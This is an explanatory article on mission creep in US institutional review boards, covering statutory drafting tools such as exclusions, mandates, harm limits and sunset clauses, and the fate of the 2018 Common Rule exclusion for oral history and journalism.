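# Statutory design tools against mission creep in research oversight bodies

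## What is mission creep in research review, and what causes it?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a US university or hospital, that must approve research on people before it starts. Its members weigh a study's risks to participants against its likely benefits and check how the researchers will ask for consent. They can approve or reject the study, but more often they ask for changes. The Canadian equivalent is called a research ethics board.

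Institutional review boards began in medical research. The oral historian Linda Shopes, in *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards*, traces them to the 1960s and 1970s, when the US Public Health Service, and then the whole federal health department, began to require independent review of the studies they funded. Federal money for medical research had grown fast since the Second World War. The public had also learned of abuses, among them Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe the course of the disease. Congress gave the boards a statutory basis in 1974. The department codified its rules in 1981, and a group of federal agencies adopted them jointly in 1991, hence the name Common Rule. The agencies revised the text in 2017, and researchers call that version the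 2018 Common Rule.

The Common Rule is a regulation made under a short statute. In the U.S. Code's *Institutional review boards; ethics guidance program*, Congress tells the Secretary of Health and Human Services to require, by regulation, that applicants for certain federal health grants have a board to review "biomedical and behavioral research involving human subjects" to protect the subjects' rights. Officials wrote nearly all the rest, including what counts as research, who counts as a human subject, and which studies need only a light check. The drafting problems they met are not specific to medicine, so the record of the Common Rule is relevant to legal drafting in general. Any law that sets up a reviewer has to define what the reviewer may look at, and someone below the legislature will have to interpret that definition years later, often under pressure.

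### Three kinds of growth

Mission creep is growth in what a body reviews or weighs beyond what its founding rules were meant to cover, without a deliberate decision by the lawmaker. In research review it takes three forms. Boards may review more activities, as when a committee set up for drug trials starts asking to see sociology students' questionnaires. They may weigh more harms, such as embarrassment or trouble for the university in addition to physical injury. Or they may add procedure to each case, such as longer forms and more rounds of revision, without reviewing more activities or weighing more harms.

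In *Ethics Creep* (2004), the sociologist Kevin Haggerty described the Canadian review system as spreading to new activities and institutions and regulating more intensely what it already covered. *Regulating Creativity* (2007), a US law review article, likewise describes boards' control as growing "broadly as well as deeply". Haggerty's "intensifying" includes both considering more kinds of harm and requiring more procedure. It helps to separate these, because a legal tool that stops a board from weighing embarrassment may do nothing to shorten its forms.

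Growth in the harms weighed is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the same committee still reviews the same studies. An essay published by the American Historical Association (2007) describes a historian who was planning to study a southern community. An IRB administrator forbade questions about race relations because the answers might "embarrass" people once they were public. The complaint has since broadened. The Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026), from a coalition of university teachers, describes a steady drift from assessing risk to participants toward supervising the content and political implications of research.

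Some growth in oversight is a deliberate update by lawmakers. In 2000 Congress ordered the health department to apply its special protections for children to all research on children that it conducts, funds or regulates. In 2014 Congress declared that federally funded research on newborns' dried blood spots would count as research on human subjects until officials updated the Common Rule. Both laws could give boards more to do, but neither is mission creep, because Congress considered a particular activity and chose to cover it.

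A British case is harder to classify. *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* describes how the main British funder of social science revised its ethics framework. Researchers had been able to skip the ethics committee when a project raised no significant ethical issue. After the revision, almost the only exempt projects were those that relied entirely on data already in the public domain. The funder rewrote its own rule openly, so under the definition above this was a deliberate update, whether or not it was wise. Critics nevertheless called it creep. Writers on "ethics creep" often don't distinguish creep from deliberate updates, so their examples need to be checked against the definition.

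The baseline for measuring creep is also disputable. Haggerty (2005), in *Accommodating Ethical Review*, follows an earlier critic, Murray Wax, in holding that the behavioral sciences came under the American rules "almost as an afterthought" to a system built for biomedicine. Their inclusion may well have been an afterthought, but it was also a decision by Congress, which wrote the word "behavioral" into the statute. A psychologist's experiment on attention therefore falls within the founding text. An oral history interview is a much more doubtful case, and the 2018 Common Rule expressly excludes it. Anyone who measures creep from the boards' medical origins will find a great deal of it, more than they would if they started from the words of the statute.

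### Four tools, and the difference between a floor and a ceiling

Lawmakers who want to prevent mission creep have four main tools. The sample wording below is imaginary, for a board that reviews drug trials.

| Tool | What it does | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion list | Places named activities wholly outside the rules | "Surveys of patients about hospital food are not research under this Act." |
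| Narrow mandate | Defines the only subjects, activities or purposes the body may act on | "The Board may review a study only if the study gives an unlicensed drug to a living person." |
| Harm limit | Names harms the reviewer must not weigh, or the only harms it may weigh | "The Board shall consider no harm other than bodily injury to participants." |
| Sunset clause | Ends a law, body or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it | "This Part ceases to have effect on 31 December 2034 unless an Act extends it." |

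Reauthorization means renewing a law, a body or its spending authority when it has expired or is about to expire.

An exclusion puts an activity outside the rules, so the law requires neither review nor a ruling that review is unnecessary. An exemption keeps the activity inside the rules but lifts most of the requirements, often after someone has confirmed that it qualifies. The Common Rule has both. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* lists four groups of activities "deemed not to be research": scholarly and journalistic work about specific individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations. A separate section exempts activities such as research on ordinary teaching methods and many surveys and interviews. Some of these exemptions apply only if a board first carries out a "limited IRB review". Even for the others,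 Shopes reports, federal officials advised in 1995 that the board, not the researcher, should decide whether a study qualifies. Exemptions can therefore leave a board to decide the limits of its own authority, which exclusions avoid.

The Common Rule also limits the harms that boards should consider by excluding the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. The rule has no sunset clause. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that the agencies re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, but nothing lapses if they fail to do so.

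Each of these tools can work as a floor or as a ceiling. A floor sets the least review the law requires and lets institutions add more, while a ceiling forbids review beyond the stated scope. The table's line on hospital food is only a floor, because it doesn't require anyone to review those surveys but still lets a cautious hospital do so. To make it a ceiling, the drafter would have to add something like "and no institution that receives funds under this Act may require their review."

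The Common Rule sets minimum protections for research subjects, and its text requires less paperwork to widen its scope than to narrow it. An agency head may require activities that the policy does not cover to comply with some or all of it, and state and local laws that give subjects more protection stay in force. An agency head may also waive the rules for covered research, but a waiver normally requires advance notice to the federal oversight office, publication, and a written justification showing that it fits the ethical principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement by a national commission. The paragraph on adding activities contains no such conditions, though other law may impose some.

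### Why boards take on more

People blame a board when a study it approved goes wrong, but seldom when it delays a harmless study for three months, and never when a student decides not to propose a study at all. The American Historical Association essay mentions, on anecdotal evidence, students who chose safer topics because they expected interference. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026), an essay in political economy, treats boards as offices with an incentive to burden other people. It calls the imbalance in blame "asymmetric accountability" and argues that overreach in such a system reinforces itself more often than anyone corrects it.

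Vague terms let boards act on this incentive. The Common Rule defines research as a "systematic investigation" that aims at "generalizable knowledge", a term it leaves undefined even after the revision. A biography or a teacher's comparison of two textbooks might contribute to such knowledge. "Interaction" with a subject includes any communication, and therefore every conversation. As for harm, a federal guidebook that Shopes quotes warned boards that guilt or embarrassment may arise "simply from thinking or talking" about one's own behavior on sensitive topics. A board that will answer for mistakes in only one direction will usually settle doubtful cases the same way each time. Without that incentive, it might settle them either way, so vagueness alone does not push a board to expand its reach.

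Around 2000, federal officials reacted to serious violations in medical research by suspending human-subjects research across whole institutions. In July 2001 they halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Four years later, a group at the University of Illinois produced the Illinois White Paper, a report on "counteracting IRB 'mission creep'". *Mission creep*, a trade-press article about the report, quotes one participant recalling, "We saw universities running scared because the feds were shutting down places." In Shopes's account, boards that already disliked risk became "hyper-vigilant" and began reviewing low-risk work in the social sciences and humanities that they had previously left alone. Suspending whole institutions probably made this worse, because an administrator with hundreds of medical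 trials to protect had good reason to be strict with everybody.

Universities also extended the rules to research that the federal government did not fund. When Shopes wrote, seventeen federal agencies subscribed to the Common Rule, but the National Endowment for the Humanities, the agency most likely to support historians, did not. Most universities nonetheless applied the rules to all research on people, with or without funding. A University of Illinois news item on the White Paper attributes this to the wish to avoid scandals and lawsuits, and the White Paper called such blanket commitments "untenable".

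The charge of creep is weaker here than it looks. The first section of the Common Rule, as it now stands, covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. But the statute behind it requires a grant applicant to have a board that reviews research "conducted at or supported by such entity", and this wording does not limit review by source of funding. Shopes adds that the regulations of the time required universities to give an assurance of ethical safeguards in all their research on people. A university lawyer who read these texts and decided to review all such research was not obviously ignoring what lawmakers had written.

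Once a review system has grown, there are people whose livelihoods depend on it. Haggerty makes this point about two popular reforms, better training for board members and a proper route of appeal. Haggerty thinks both are reasonable but fears that training would strengthen a group of university officials whose careers depend on the review system, and that appeals would add another layer of procedure.

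Sources disagree about whether boards want the extra work. In *Institutional Review Boards in Crisis*, Roehr quotes a source who says that the creep comes from outside: "It's not like the IRB is saying, 'we want to do everything.'" Roehr uses "mission creep" to mean added duties without added funds, which boards seem unlikely to want. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* instead describes "motivated mission expansion". A tight mandate addressed to the board should restrain it if it is seeking power. But if the pressure comes from university lawyers and federal investigators, the mandate will leave that pressure in place, and the university can create a second committee to do what the board no longer may.

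### Drift by the agency and drift by the legislature

Political scientists and economists studied the same difficulty in government agencies. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat the procedures a law sets for an agency as part of a bargain. The legislators and the president who pass the law each know that the others will later be tempted to press the agency for results outside the deal, so they fix in advance how the agency must work. The same three scholars, writing as McNollgast in *The Political Economy of Law*, describe the method as sequential game theory, in which the players move in turn and those who write the rules anticipate what the agency and the courts will do with them.

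Agency drift occurs when an agency moves away from the bargain behind its law while the law stays the same. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, a 1987 paper excerpted on Wikisum, describes how procedures restrain this drift. Requiring an agency to collect and publish information gives politicians warning and makes their threat of punishment more credible. Citizens and courts take on part of the burden of policing the agency. Procedures can also make it harder for the agency to act against the groups the law was meant to favor.

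An IRB has little of this machinery. Congress instructs a secretary, the secretary and other agencies write regulations, a university signs an assurance, and a committee of university staff and outsiders makes the decisions. The mission can drift at each step, and very little information travels back up the chain. The reforms that the Academic Freedom Alliance endorsed in 2026 include open deliberation, named reviewers and timely decisions, which suggests that researchers think these are missing.

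In a reply printed with the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that the coalition that made the bargain will not hold office for ever and that its successors can undo it, a problem known as legislative drift. Later legislators may cut the agency's funding, rewrite its procedures or, most importantly for a review body, add tasks. Adding a task by legislative vote is a deliberate decision, so it falls outside the definition of mission creep, but it can do the same damage when founders want a body to keep to one purpose for decades.

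The two kinds of drift need different defenses. An exclusion list, a narrow mandate or a harm limit is an instruction to the agency, and a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Close supervision by the legislature keeps an agency to its purpose only while the legislature shares that purpose. Once it no longer does, it can use the same controls to redirect the agency.

### What the accounts rest on, and the case for wider review

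Most of the evidence for mission creep in research review is testimony. *Ethics Creep* is an analysis by Haggerty, a serving board member who reports four years in the role. It examines the scope of ethics protocols, boards' concept of harm, consent, and the presumption of anonymity, and compares the treatment of academics with that of journalists who do similar work. The Illinois White Paper draws on what its participants had seen at their own and other universities; one of its leading voices, C. K. Gunsalus, had been executive secretary of an IRB. The historian Zachary Schrag's *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) draws instead on archival records and interviews with people who shaped the American system. It is the strongest of the three on what the founders intended, and therefore on whether later growth departed from it. But archives can show how officials came to cover the social sciences without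 showing how much good or harm the coverage did.

Few figures exist on the effects of mission creep. University Affairs' *Beyond protection?* reports a survey in which Canadian social scientists wrote to 4,625 faculty members. Of the 620 who answered, 58 percent said that ethics review had deterred them from doing research at all. The response rate was only about 13 percent, and people with a grievance are more likely to reply, so the true share could lie anywhere in a wide range. If none of the non-respondents had been deterred, it would be about 8 percent, which is still some 360 researchers. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* presents the mechanism with confidence but ends by calling for someone to quantify the costs.

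*Resisting the seduction of "ethics creep"* questions whether ethics review develops in a single direction, as Haggerty's term suggests. It takes data from a study of how accessible ethics review is to community-engaged research, and uses Michel Foucault's ideas to show complexity and contradiction in the system.

A more basic reply is that wider review responded to real harms. In medicine hardly anyone disputes this. Haggerty, who sides with the boards' fiercest critics, acknowledges a "litany of documented ethical abuses" in medical and biological research, and the chair of the Academic Freedom Alliance's drafting committee calls the boards' role there necessary and vital. The suspensions that frightened universities followed actual violations. Social science has its own cases, such as *Tearoom Trade* (1970), for which the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets,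 traced many of them through their license plates, and later interviewed them at home under a pretext. If exposed at the time, the men could have lost their jobs or been jailed. Shopes, too, accepts that an interview can expose a person to prosecution or loss of reputation.

Haggerty answers that the risks of social research are, on the whole, far smaller. To be reasonable, review should serve an important purpose that no lighter method could serve, and Haggerty suggests that ethics training, professional codes and exemptions for whole low-risk fields might do as well. A defender of the boards can respond that scandals in social science are rare partly because boards exist. Testimony cannot settle this disagreement, because that would take a comparison of similar research with and without review, which writers on either side seldom have.

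### The blame problem as a sum

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensible people can produce too much review. Suppose that a certain kind of study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a scandal, and that a scandal would take the board 5,000 hours of investigations, hearings and repair. Review prevents the scandal, and takes the board 1 hour and the researcher 10.

Review saves the board an expected 5 hours (5,000 divided by 1,000) and takes 1 hour of its time, so the board reviews. But each review takes 11 hours of everyone's time combined, which wastes 6 hours overall, even though continuing to review makes sense for the board.

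Let *p* be the chance of a scandal, *B* the harm it would do to the board, *H* the harm to everyone else, *b* the hours the board spends on review and *r* the hours the researcher spends. The board reviews a study when *pB* > *b*, but review is worth having only when *p*(*B* + *H*) > *b* + *r*. With *H* at zero, as above, the board will review any study with a chance of scandal over 1 in 5,000, while review is worth having only above roughly 1 in 455. The board therefore reviews all the studies between those two figures even though reviewing them isn't worth the time it takes.

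The defenders' reply concerns *H*, the harm to participants. If a scandal also does participants harm worth more than 6,000 hours, the total benefit of the review exceeds 11 hours and the review was justified. The same incentive can also produce too little review. Where nobody would trace a harm back to the board, *B* is close to zero however large *H* may be, so the board has no selfish reason to look for the harm.

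An exclusion list lowers *B*, the hours a board would lose to a scandal. When the law places an activity outside the rules, the board can tell its critics that it had no duty to review it. If that reduces *B* from 5,000 hours to 500, the expected saving from review falls to half an hour. Review takes an hour, so the board stops reviewing the activity. If the law sets only a floor, the excuse is weaker because the university could have chosen to review the activity anyway. If *B* falls only to 2,000, an hour of review still saves an expected 2 hours, and the board goes on reviewing what the law has excluded.

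A narrow mandate gives the same protection to everything outside its definition. Its particular advantage is that it lets the drafter choose *p*, the chance of scandal. If the mandate covers only studies with a 1 in 100 chance of scandal, review saves an expected 50 hours and takes 11 in total, so the board's interests align with everyone else's. This depends on the drafter having correctly guessed which studies carry that risk.

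A harm limit removes some of the bad outcomes a board may consider. Suppose embarrassment, which the board may no longer weigh, accounted for half the chance of scandal. The board's saving falls to 2.5 hours, which is still more than 1, so studies keep coming to it. The gain comes from a lower *r*. With fewer questions to answer, the researcher might spend 4 hours instead of the 10 the old form took, and the loss on each review would shrink from 6 hours to 2.5.

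A sunset clause affects a board's decision on an individual study only if the board is thinking about renewal. If it is, the board bears some of *r*, because researchers can complain to the legislators who will vote. A board that counts half of the researcher's 10 hours as its own weighs a burden of 6 against a saving of 5, so it lets the study proceed. If no researcher comes to the hearing, or the legislature renews without holding one, the board bears none of the 10 hours.

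A ceiling leaves every term unchanged and takes the decision away from the board. It is therefore the surest way to stop wasteful reviews, but it also stops worthwhile ones wherever the drafter has set *H* too low.

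## Did the 2018 exclusion of oral history and journalism hold?

The exclusion has held in federal law but less well at universities. Since the 2018 Common Rule took general effect in January 2019, no federal regulation has required a historian to consult an institutional review board before interviewing a retired senator about the senator's career. Many universities still expect historians to submit a form before such an interview, and the Oral History Association, which fought over board review for some twenty years, now tells its members that only a board can decide whether they qualify for the exclusion.

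### The 2003 letter and what became of it

Boards began asking to review oral history in the mid-1990s. A background note by the National Coalition for History, which the American Historical Association (2017) republished, describes boards that told historians to submit their questions in advance, promise anonymity or even destroy their tapes and transcripts. Such demands make sense for an anonymous health survey, where a name only adds risk, but they make little sense for oral history, because readers can't weigh testimony without knowing who gave it.

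In 1998 federal officials added oral history to the list of research eligible for "expedited" review, in which one or a few board members review a study instead of the full board. Many administrators took the listing as proof that oral history was research and therefore needed some kind of review.

In August 2003 the American Historical Association and the Oral History Association tried to settle the matter by agreement, sending a draft policy statement to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the boards. They argued that "generalizable knowledge" could not simply mean knowledge that lends itself to generalizations, because all scholarship would then qualify, and that historians explain a particular past and do not look for laws that predict the future.

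Carome (2003), in a letter written as OHRP's associate director for regulatory affairs, agreed that oral history interviewing "in general" did not meet the definition of research and did not need a board's review. But Carome spoke only for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), not for the other agencies that had adopted the Common Rule. Carome added that work that did meet the definition might sometimes use oral history methods, and a board would then have to review it unless an exemption applied.

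The two associations treated the letter as a complete exclusion. In a passage that the Online Ethics Center quotes, they held that oral history could proceed outside board review "without seeking formal exemption."

Five weeks after the letter, Carome discussed it with staff at UCLA. The Office for Protection of Research Subjects' *Outline of October 30, 2003 Discussion with Dr. Michael Carome* gives three tests, each with an example. Filming Holocaust survivors so that a museum can show their testimony is not research, because the sole purpose is to record particular experiences. Interviewing Gulf War veterans to draw conclusions or inform policy is research. Interviewing surviving Negro League baseball players to create an archive for later researchers is also research.

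The archive test reversed much of what the letter had granted. Oral historians, by their association's definition, gather and preserve historical information, and a main reason to preserve it is so that others can study it. The veterans test was nearly as broad, since almost all historians who interview people draw conclusions from the interviews. According to the outline, OHRP had not drafted the historians' statement, and the statement was not OHRP guidance.

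For the next two years OHRP stood by both documents. In December 2003, as *Protocols involving oral history still need review* (2004) reports, Carome sent the three tests to an administrator at Northern Illinois University who had asked for clarification. In January 2004 Carome assured Shopes and Ritchie (2004), who had represented the two associations in the talks, that OHRP still agreed with their statement. Carome (2005), in *Clarification of OHRP's Position on Oral History Information*, maintained that the UCLA outline and the letter did not conflict. On this account, taking an oral history is like drawing blood or X-raying a chest, which is not research in itself but can be used in research. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that some oral history counts as research. A board still needed to know which oral history did, and the tests and the statement led to different answers.

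Shopes and Ritchie reported in March 2004 that most campus projects had been able to proceed without submitting protocols. Two years later, the American Historical Association (2006) reported less encouraging results. Its staff had reviewed policies on the websites of 152 research universities with doctoral programs in history and a random sample of 100 other four-year institutions. Almost 95 percent of the sites mentioned oral history only in passing, as one of the methods eligible for expedited review. Just eleven discussed the agreement with OHRP. The University of Texas at Austin had adopted it, but UCLA announced that the exchange had changed neither the federal interpretation nor its own policy, and other universities followed UCLA.

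The survey covered what universities posted, not what their boards did, and the association added that much oral history never came to a board's attention. When it did, a board could halt more than the interviews. At Hunter College in New York, a board ordered the historian Bernadette McCauley to stop all research on a subject, including the parts that involved no interviews, until it was satisfied that McCauley had broken no rule. Later that year, the American Historical Association said it had been unable to stem a "tide of mission creep".

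The agreement failed partly because it lacked the legal force of a regulation. The association found that most administrators regarded the regulations as binding law and the letter as one official's interpretation of them. Universities could ignore the letter without risk, but if they relied on it, they had to trust that OHRP would not change its position. Historians therefore needed a change to the regulation itself.

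### Eleven proposed exclusions, of which four survived

HHS began revising the Common Rule in 2011 with an advance notice that suggested a category of "excused" research. In September 2015, it and the other agencies went further and proposed a class of excluded activities that would need no review. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, counts eleven. Six were activities that the agencies did not consider research, including oral history and journalism. Four were low-risk studies, such as surveys and interviews, that other laws already controlled. The last was a narrow use of biological samples with no names attached.

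Commenters complained that the new class would confuse people. They asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how to document the decision. The agencies dropped the class and moved surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behavior into the exemptions, in some cases requiring a limited board review. They removed the proposed exclusions for quality improvement and program improvement altogether.

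The agencies kept four of the original six exclusions and moved them into the definition of research. In the preamble to the final rule, HHS explained that it listed them "to make clear that they are not within the jurisdiction of the rule."

The move kept the legal effect but dropped the label "exclusion," which has misled careful readers. Walch-Patterson, who works in a hospital's research protection program, writes that the final rule contained no exclusions, although a table in the same article marks four of the eleven proposed exclusions as "deemed not research."

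### What the regulation excludes

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) gives the revised definition of research at 45 CFR 46.102(l). It keeps the general definition used before 2018 but now excludes four kinds of activity.

| Activity "deemed not to be research" | Main limit | Whose authority stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly and journalistic work | It must "focus directly on the specific individuals" it collects information about | Nobody's |
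| Public health surveillance | Only what a public health authority needs in order to identify, monitor, assess or investigate signals, outbreaks and similar conditions | The public health authority that conducts, orders or authorizes it |
| Criminal justice | Work by or for a criminal justice agency, solely for criminal justice or investigative purposes | The law or court order that authorizes it |
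| National security | Authorized operations in support of intelligence, homeland security, defense or other national security missions | Each agency, which determines what qualifies |

As the last column shows, an epidemiologist tracing an outbreak can point to the health department that requested the work, and an intelligence analyst can point to the agency, but a biographer can rely only on their own reading of the exclusion. The commenters' question of who decides therefore went unanswered for the one category that belongs to individual scholars, and universities were free to answer it themselves.

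The exclusion became broader after the 2015 draft, which named oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship. The final text opens with "scholarly and journalistic activities" in general and lists those fields as examples, along with literary criticism and legal research. Schrag, in *United States of America Frees Oral History*, welcomed the change because "freedom depends on the activity, not the discipline." A law professor who interviews the parties to a famous case no longer has to argue that the work is history.

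Both versions require the work to focus directly on the individuals concerned. HHS explained in July 2018 guidance that whether a project meets this requirement depends on its purpose and design. A biographer may gather facts to show that someone does not deserve a good reputation. The biographer's duty is to portray that person accurately, so a rule that researchers must minimize harm to their subjects would be inappropriate. Even a medical case report can qualify for the exclusion if its purpose is to describe one patient's unusual complaint. An ethnographer who interviews villagers to learn about local customs does not qualify, because the findings concern the group.

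The exclusion clearly covers work about particular individuals and clearly omits work that generalizes well beyond them, but its application to work in between is less clear. Suppose a historian interviews forty people who worked at a steel mill before it closed. A book of their life stories would fall within the exclusion, while a book arguing that mill closures break up families would fall outside it. Most historians would write something in between, an account of this mill and this town. HHS's remarks on ethnography suggest that such an account is about a community and so falls outside the exclusion. In 2004 Shopes and Ritchie had taken the opposite view, that interviews do not become research just because the speakers share a group or an event, or because somebody later draws historical generalizations from them.

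The mill historian can also argue that a project that falls outside the exclusion is not automatically research. It must still meet the main definition, and HHS writes only that such work "may" do so. A board that treats the limiting phrase as the whole test will skip this step and claim more authority than the regulation gives it.

Political scientists gained less than historians from the 2018 rule, which deleted an earlier exemption for surveys and interviews of public officials. Schrag notes that the agencies' announcement extends the exclusion to scholars who want to hold specific officials up to public scrutiny. A study of how state legislators in general decide would need some other exemption.

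The agencies published the final rule on January 19, 2017, to take effect a year later, and then postponed it twice. General compliance began on January 21, 2019. In the second half of 2018, universities could adopt three burden-reducing provisions early, including this exclusion. PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, noted in *OHRP releases three draft guidance documents related to the revised Common Rule* that the three had to be adopted together and that any study using them would have to move to the full new rule in January. HHS issued its guidance on the exclusion for this interim period as a draft, and still posts it as one.

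### "Exempt" or "excluded"?

In *Information about IRBs and Oral History*, which the Oral History Association posted in September 2025, Larson (2025) writes that the revisions "exempted certain oral history projects" and cites 46.102(l). According to Larson, exemption does not let a historian bypass the board. Most institutions still require an initial determination, and "exemption cannot be decided by the person undertaking the work," so the historian must submit a form.

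This may well describe many campuses accurately, but it is wrong about federal law. The exclusion is in paragraph 46.102(l), which defines research. The exemptions are in a different section, 46.104, which applies to "research activities," so an activity that the regulation deems not to be research cannot be exempt research. HHS writes in its draft guidance that the excluded activities do not have to meet the regulations' requirements. Federal law therefore does not require a determination or a form to request one.

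Larson attributes the practice to HHS guidelines. OHRP's predecessor advised in 1995 that researchers should not judge their own status, but that advice concerned exemptions. Even for exemptions, the opening paragraph of 46.104 does not name anyone who must confirm that a study qualifies. In an interview for IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017), Schrag hoped that universities would again let social scientists decide for themselves, as in the 1980s, "when exempt meant exempt."

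The Oral History Association had used "exempt" and "exclude" inconsistently from the beginning. Its *Six Month Delay in Implementation of Changes to the Common Rule* (2018) announced a delay to rules that "exempt oral history from review." Louis Kyriakoudes, who wrote the update before Larson's, correctly stated in 2020 that the revisions "exclude" it. By 2025 the association had nearly reversed its 2003 advice that members need not even ask for an exemption. The error matters because a historian who thinks the law requires a form has no reason to ask the university why it wants one.

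Larson also correctly notes that a board may go beyond the federal baseline but not fall below it, and that the definition of research applies only for the purposes of the regulation. Historians therefore need not take the definition as a judgment on their scholarship.

Larson also reports that a number of university boards look especially hard at graduate students' work because they think a thesis usually contains something that "might look very much like generalizable knowledge." The regulation does not support treating students differently. Its definition of a human subject refers to investigators "whether professional or student," and the exclusion depends on a project's focus, not on whether it earns a degree. A doctoral dissertation on the life of one labor organizer qualifies for the exclusion as well as a professor's book on the same person does. In 2006, the American Historical Association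 had suggested a more practical reason for the scrutiny, which is that deans' offices typically review dissertations before final approval, while much faculty work passes through no such office. Boards may scrutinize students more because their work is easier to check, whether or not their interviews carry more risk.

### What universities have written since

Iowa State University's *IRB Guidance for Oral History, Journalism, Biography, and Historical Scholarship Projects* (2020) describes the procedure closest to the federal text. Researchers decide for themselves whether a project meets the definition of research, and if it does not, they need not submit an application. Those who are unsure or want documentation can take an online self-test or message the staff. The staff assume that anyone who submits an application has already concluded that the project is research.

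The same document shows how a university can narrow an exclusion while applying it. In Iowa State's example, a biographer needs no approval to interview a governor, her aides and her critics for an account of her term in office. If the biographer conducts similar interviews for a study of race and gender among women of color in leadership positions, the project becomes research. This example follows HHS's draft fairly closely. But Iowa State also requires approval for interviews for "a student's thesis or dissertation research", a condition that is not in the regulation.

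Kenyon College states that oral histories do not require approval unless the researcher uses them to develop generalized knowledge, for instance by drawing conclusions about a larger group. St. Olaf College also distinguishes oral histories from the inquiries its board oversees. Indiana University's *Institutional Review Boards*, which is course material rather than policy, quotes the regulation and concludes that oral historians in the United States do not have to obtain approval.

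Other universities still use the 2003 tests. The University of Wisconsin–Madison repeats them, including the one about archives. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Office of Human Research Ethics SOP 3501* applies the university's rules only to projects that have a prospective plan to answer a research question and are designed to draw general conclusions, "inform policy, or generalize findings." Requiring both keeps a good deal of oral history outside the rules. But the phrase about informing policy comes from Carome's conversation with UCLA and is not in the federal definition. Someone who records the life stories of former foster children in the hope that legislators will read them could therefore fall under Chapel Hill's test even though the federal exclusion covers the work. The University of Maine's *Information About Oral History Activities* reproduces Carome's explanation of the words "in general."

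The archive test is particularly hard to reconcile with the present regulation. The exclusion covers the "collection and use of information" about specific individuals, which on a natural reading includes recording ballplayers' memories for a library. A sociologist's later use of the recordings to study segregation in sport would be a separate project. Universities that kept the old test are in effect still following notes from an old compromise, which interpreted a regulation that has since been replaced.

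Of these institutions, Iowa State most clearly leaves the decision to the researcher, though it expressly requires students working on theses and dissertations to submit an application. A historian could apply the other universities' tests alone, but the published tests do not show whether the campus office expects to see a form first. These policies are too few to confirm or refute Larson's statement that most institutions expect one.

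The Oral History Association's *Fill Out Our Survey* (2025) invited responses until July 11, 2025, from anyone who had carried out an oral history project in the previous ten years at an institution with a review board. The survey may produce better figures, but no results appear to be public yet. Any results will need careful reading because the ten-year window includes about three and a half years before the new rule applied. Repeating the 2006 website survey at the same 252 institutions would be a better test of the exclusion because the earlier results would provide a baseline.

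### Why the forms survived

The Common Rule sets only minimum requirements, so the exclusion ended the federal duty to review oral history but did not limit a university's power over its own staff and students. Iowa State's guidance cites both university policy and the federal regulations as sources of its requirements, and other universities can do the same for activities the regulations leave out.

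The agencies also kept their freedom to extend the Common Rule to research that it did not otherwise cover. In 2015 they had proposed requiring a department head to give public notice before doing so. They dropped this requirement from the final rule because, HHS explained, it could hinder a department that needed to move quickly.

The 2018 rule did remove one federal commitment that had tied universities to wider review. Universities used to be able to "check the box," which meant promising the federal government that they would hold all their research to Common Rule standards, whoever paid for it. Schrag told IRB Advisor that the new rule abolished the box and that, with luck, individual universities would no longer need statements excluding oral history, such as the one at George Mason University, where he teaches. That was too hopeful, because universities were still free to continue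 the wider review by choice.

Many institutions had reasons to continue reviewing the excluded work. Young, reporting for the trade press on the first period under the new rule, describes a tradition of giving more oversight than the regulations require, which kept institutions from fully using the new flexibility. Adrienne Bonilla, a compliance officer at the University at Albany, mentioned worries about liability and other matters outside the boards' remit. These pressures originally drove boards to expand, and changing the federal definition of research does little to relieve them.

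### The case for local review

Defenders of a local check can point out that the exclusion depends on purpose, and that researchers are not neutral judges of their own purposes. Someone who wants to start interviewing next week has an incentive to describe a study of a community as a set of portraits. The administrator at Northern Illinois who wrote to OHRP in 2003 worried, more charitably, that researchers would begin in good faith and learn afterwards that they should have applied. A short form at the outset protects them from that mistake.

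Interviews can also do harm, and some of the risks are new. Larson notes that oral historians can no longer be sure whether AI companies are harvesting the interviews they put online, which makes it harder to tell a narrator what consent involves. An office that sees many consent forms might think of this when a historian working alone does not. Tribal review boards, which Larson describes as increasingly common, have a separate claim to oversight because they answer to the communities that the interviews concern. Outsiders have no right to ignore these boards just because a federal definition relieves a university of its duties.

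HHS and Schrag point out that historians and journalists have their own ethical codes, which for oral history include consent. Schrag argues that universities have censured scholars who breached such codes. He also argues that advance review of research plans, which developed around quantitative experiments, suits interviews badly because the conversation changes as it goes. The objection to review is stronger for journalism and critical biography, because a board whose job is to reduce harm to the person under study has no good way to assess a project that legitimately sets out to damage that person's reputation.

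The defenders' argument is strongest for projects like the steel mill history, where the regulation is vaguest. An optional consultation like Iowa State's would address most of their concern in those cases. The argument does not justify making every biographer file a form. Compulsory determinations also shift power to the boards, because a board that must confirm each exclusion can narrow it case by case, as some did after 2003.

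### What a ceiling would have required

A hypothetical limit on oversight of scholars and journalists might read: "No institution that receives funds under this policy shall require an investigator to obtain approval, or a determination of status, from an IRB or similar body before beginning an activity described in paragraph (l)(1)."

If that sentence omitted "a determination of status," the practice Larson describes could continue unchanged. If it omitted "or similar body," a university could move its historians to a committee with another name. But replacing "similar body" with "any body" would stop a dissertation committee from approving a student's proposal. The drafter would also have to allow for review by tribal boards.

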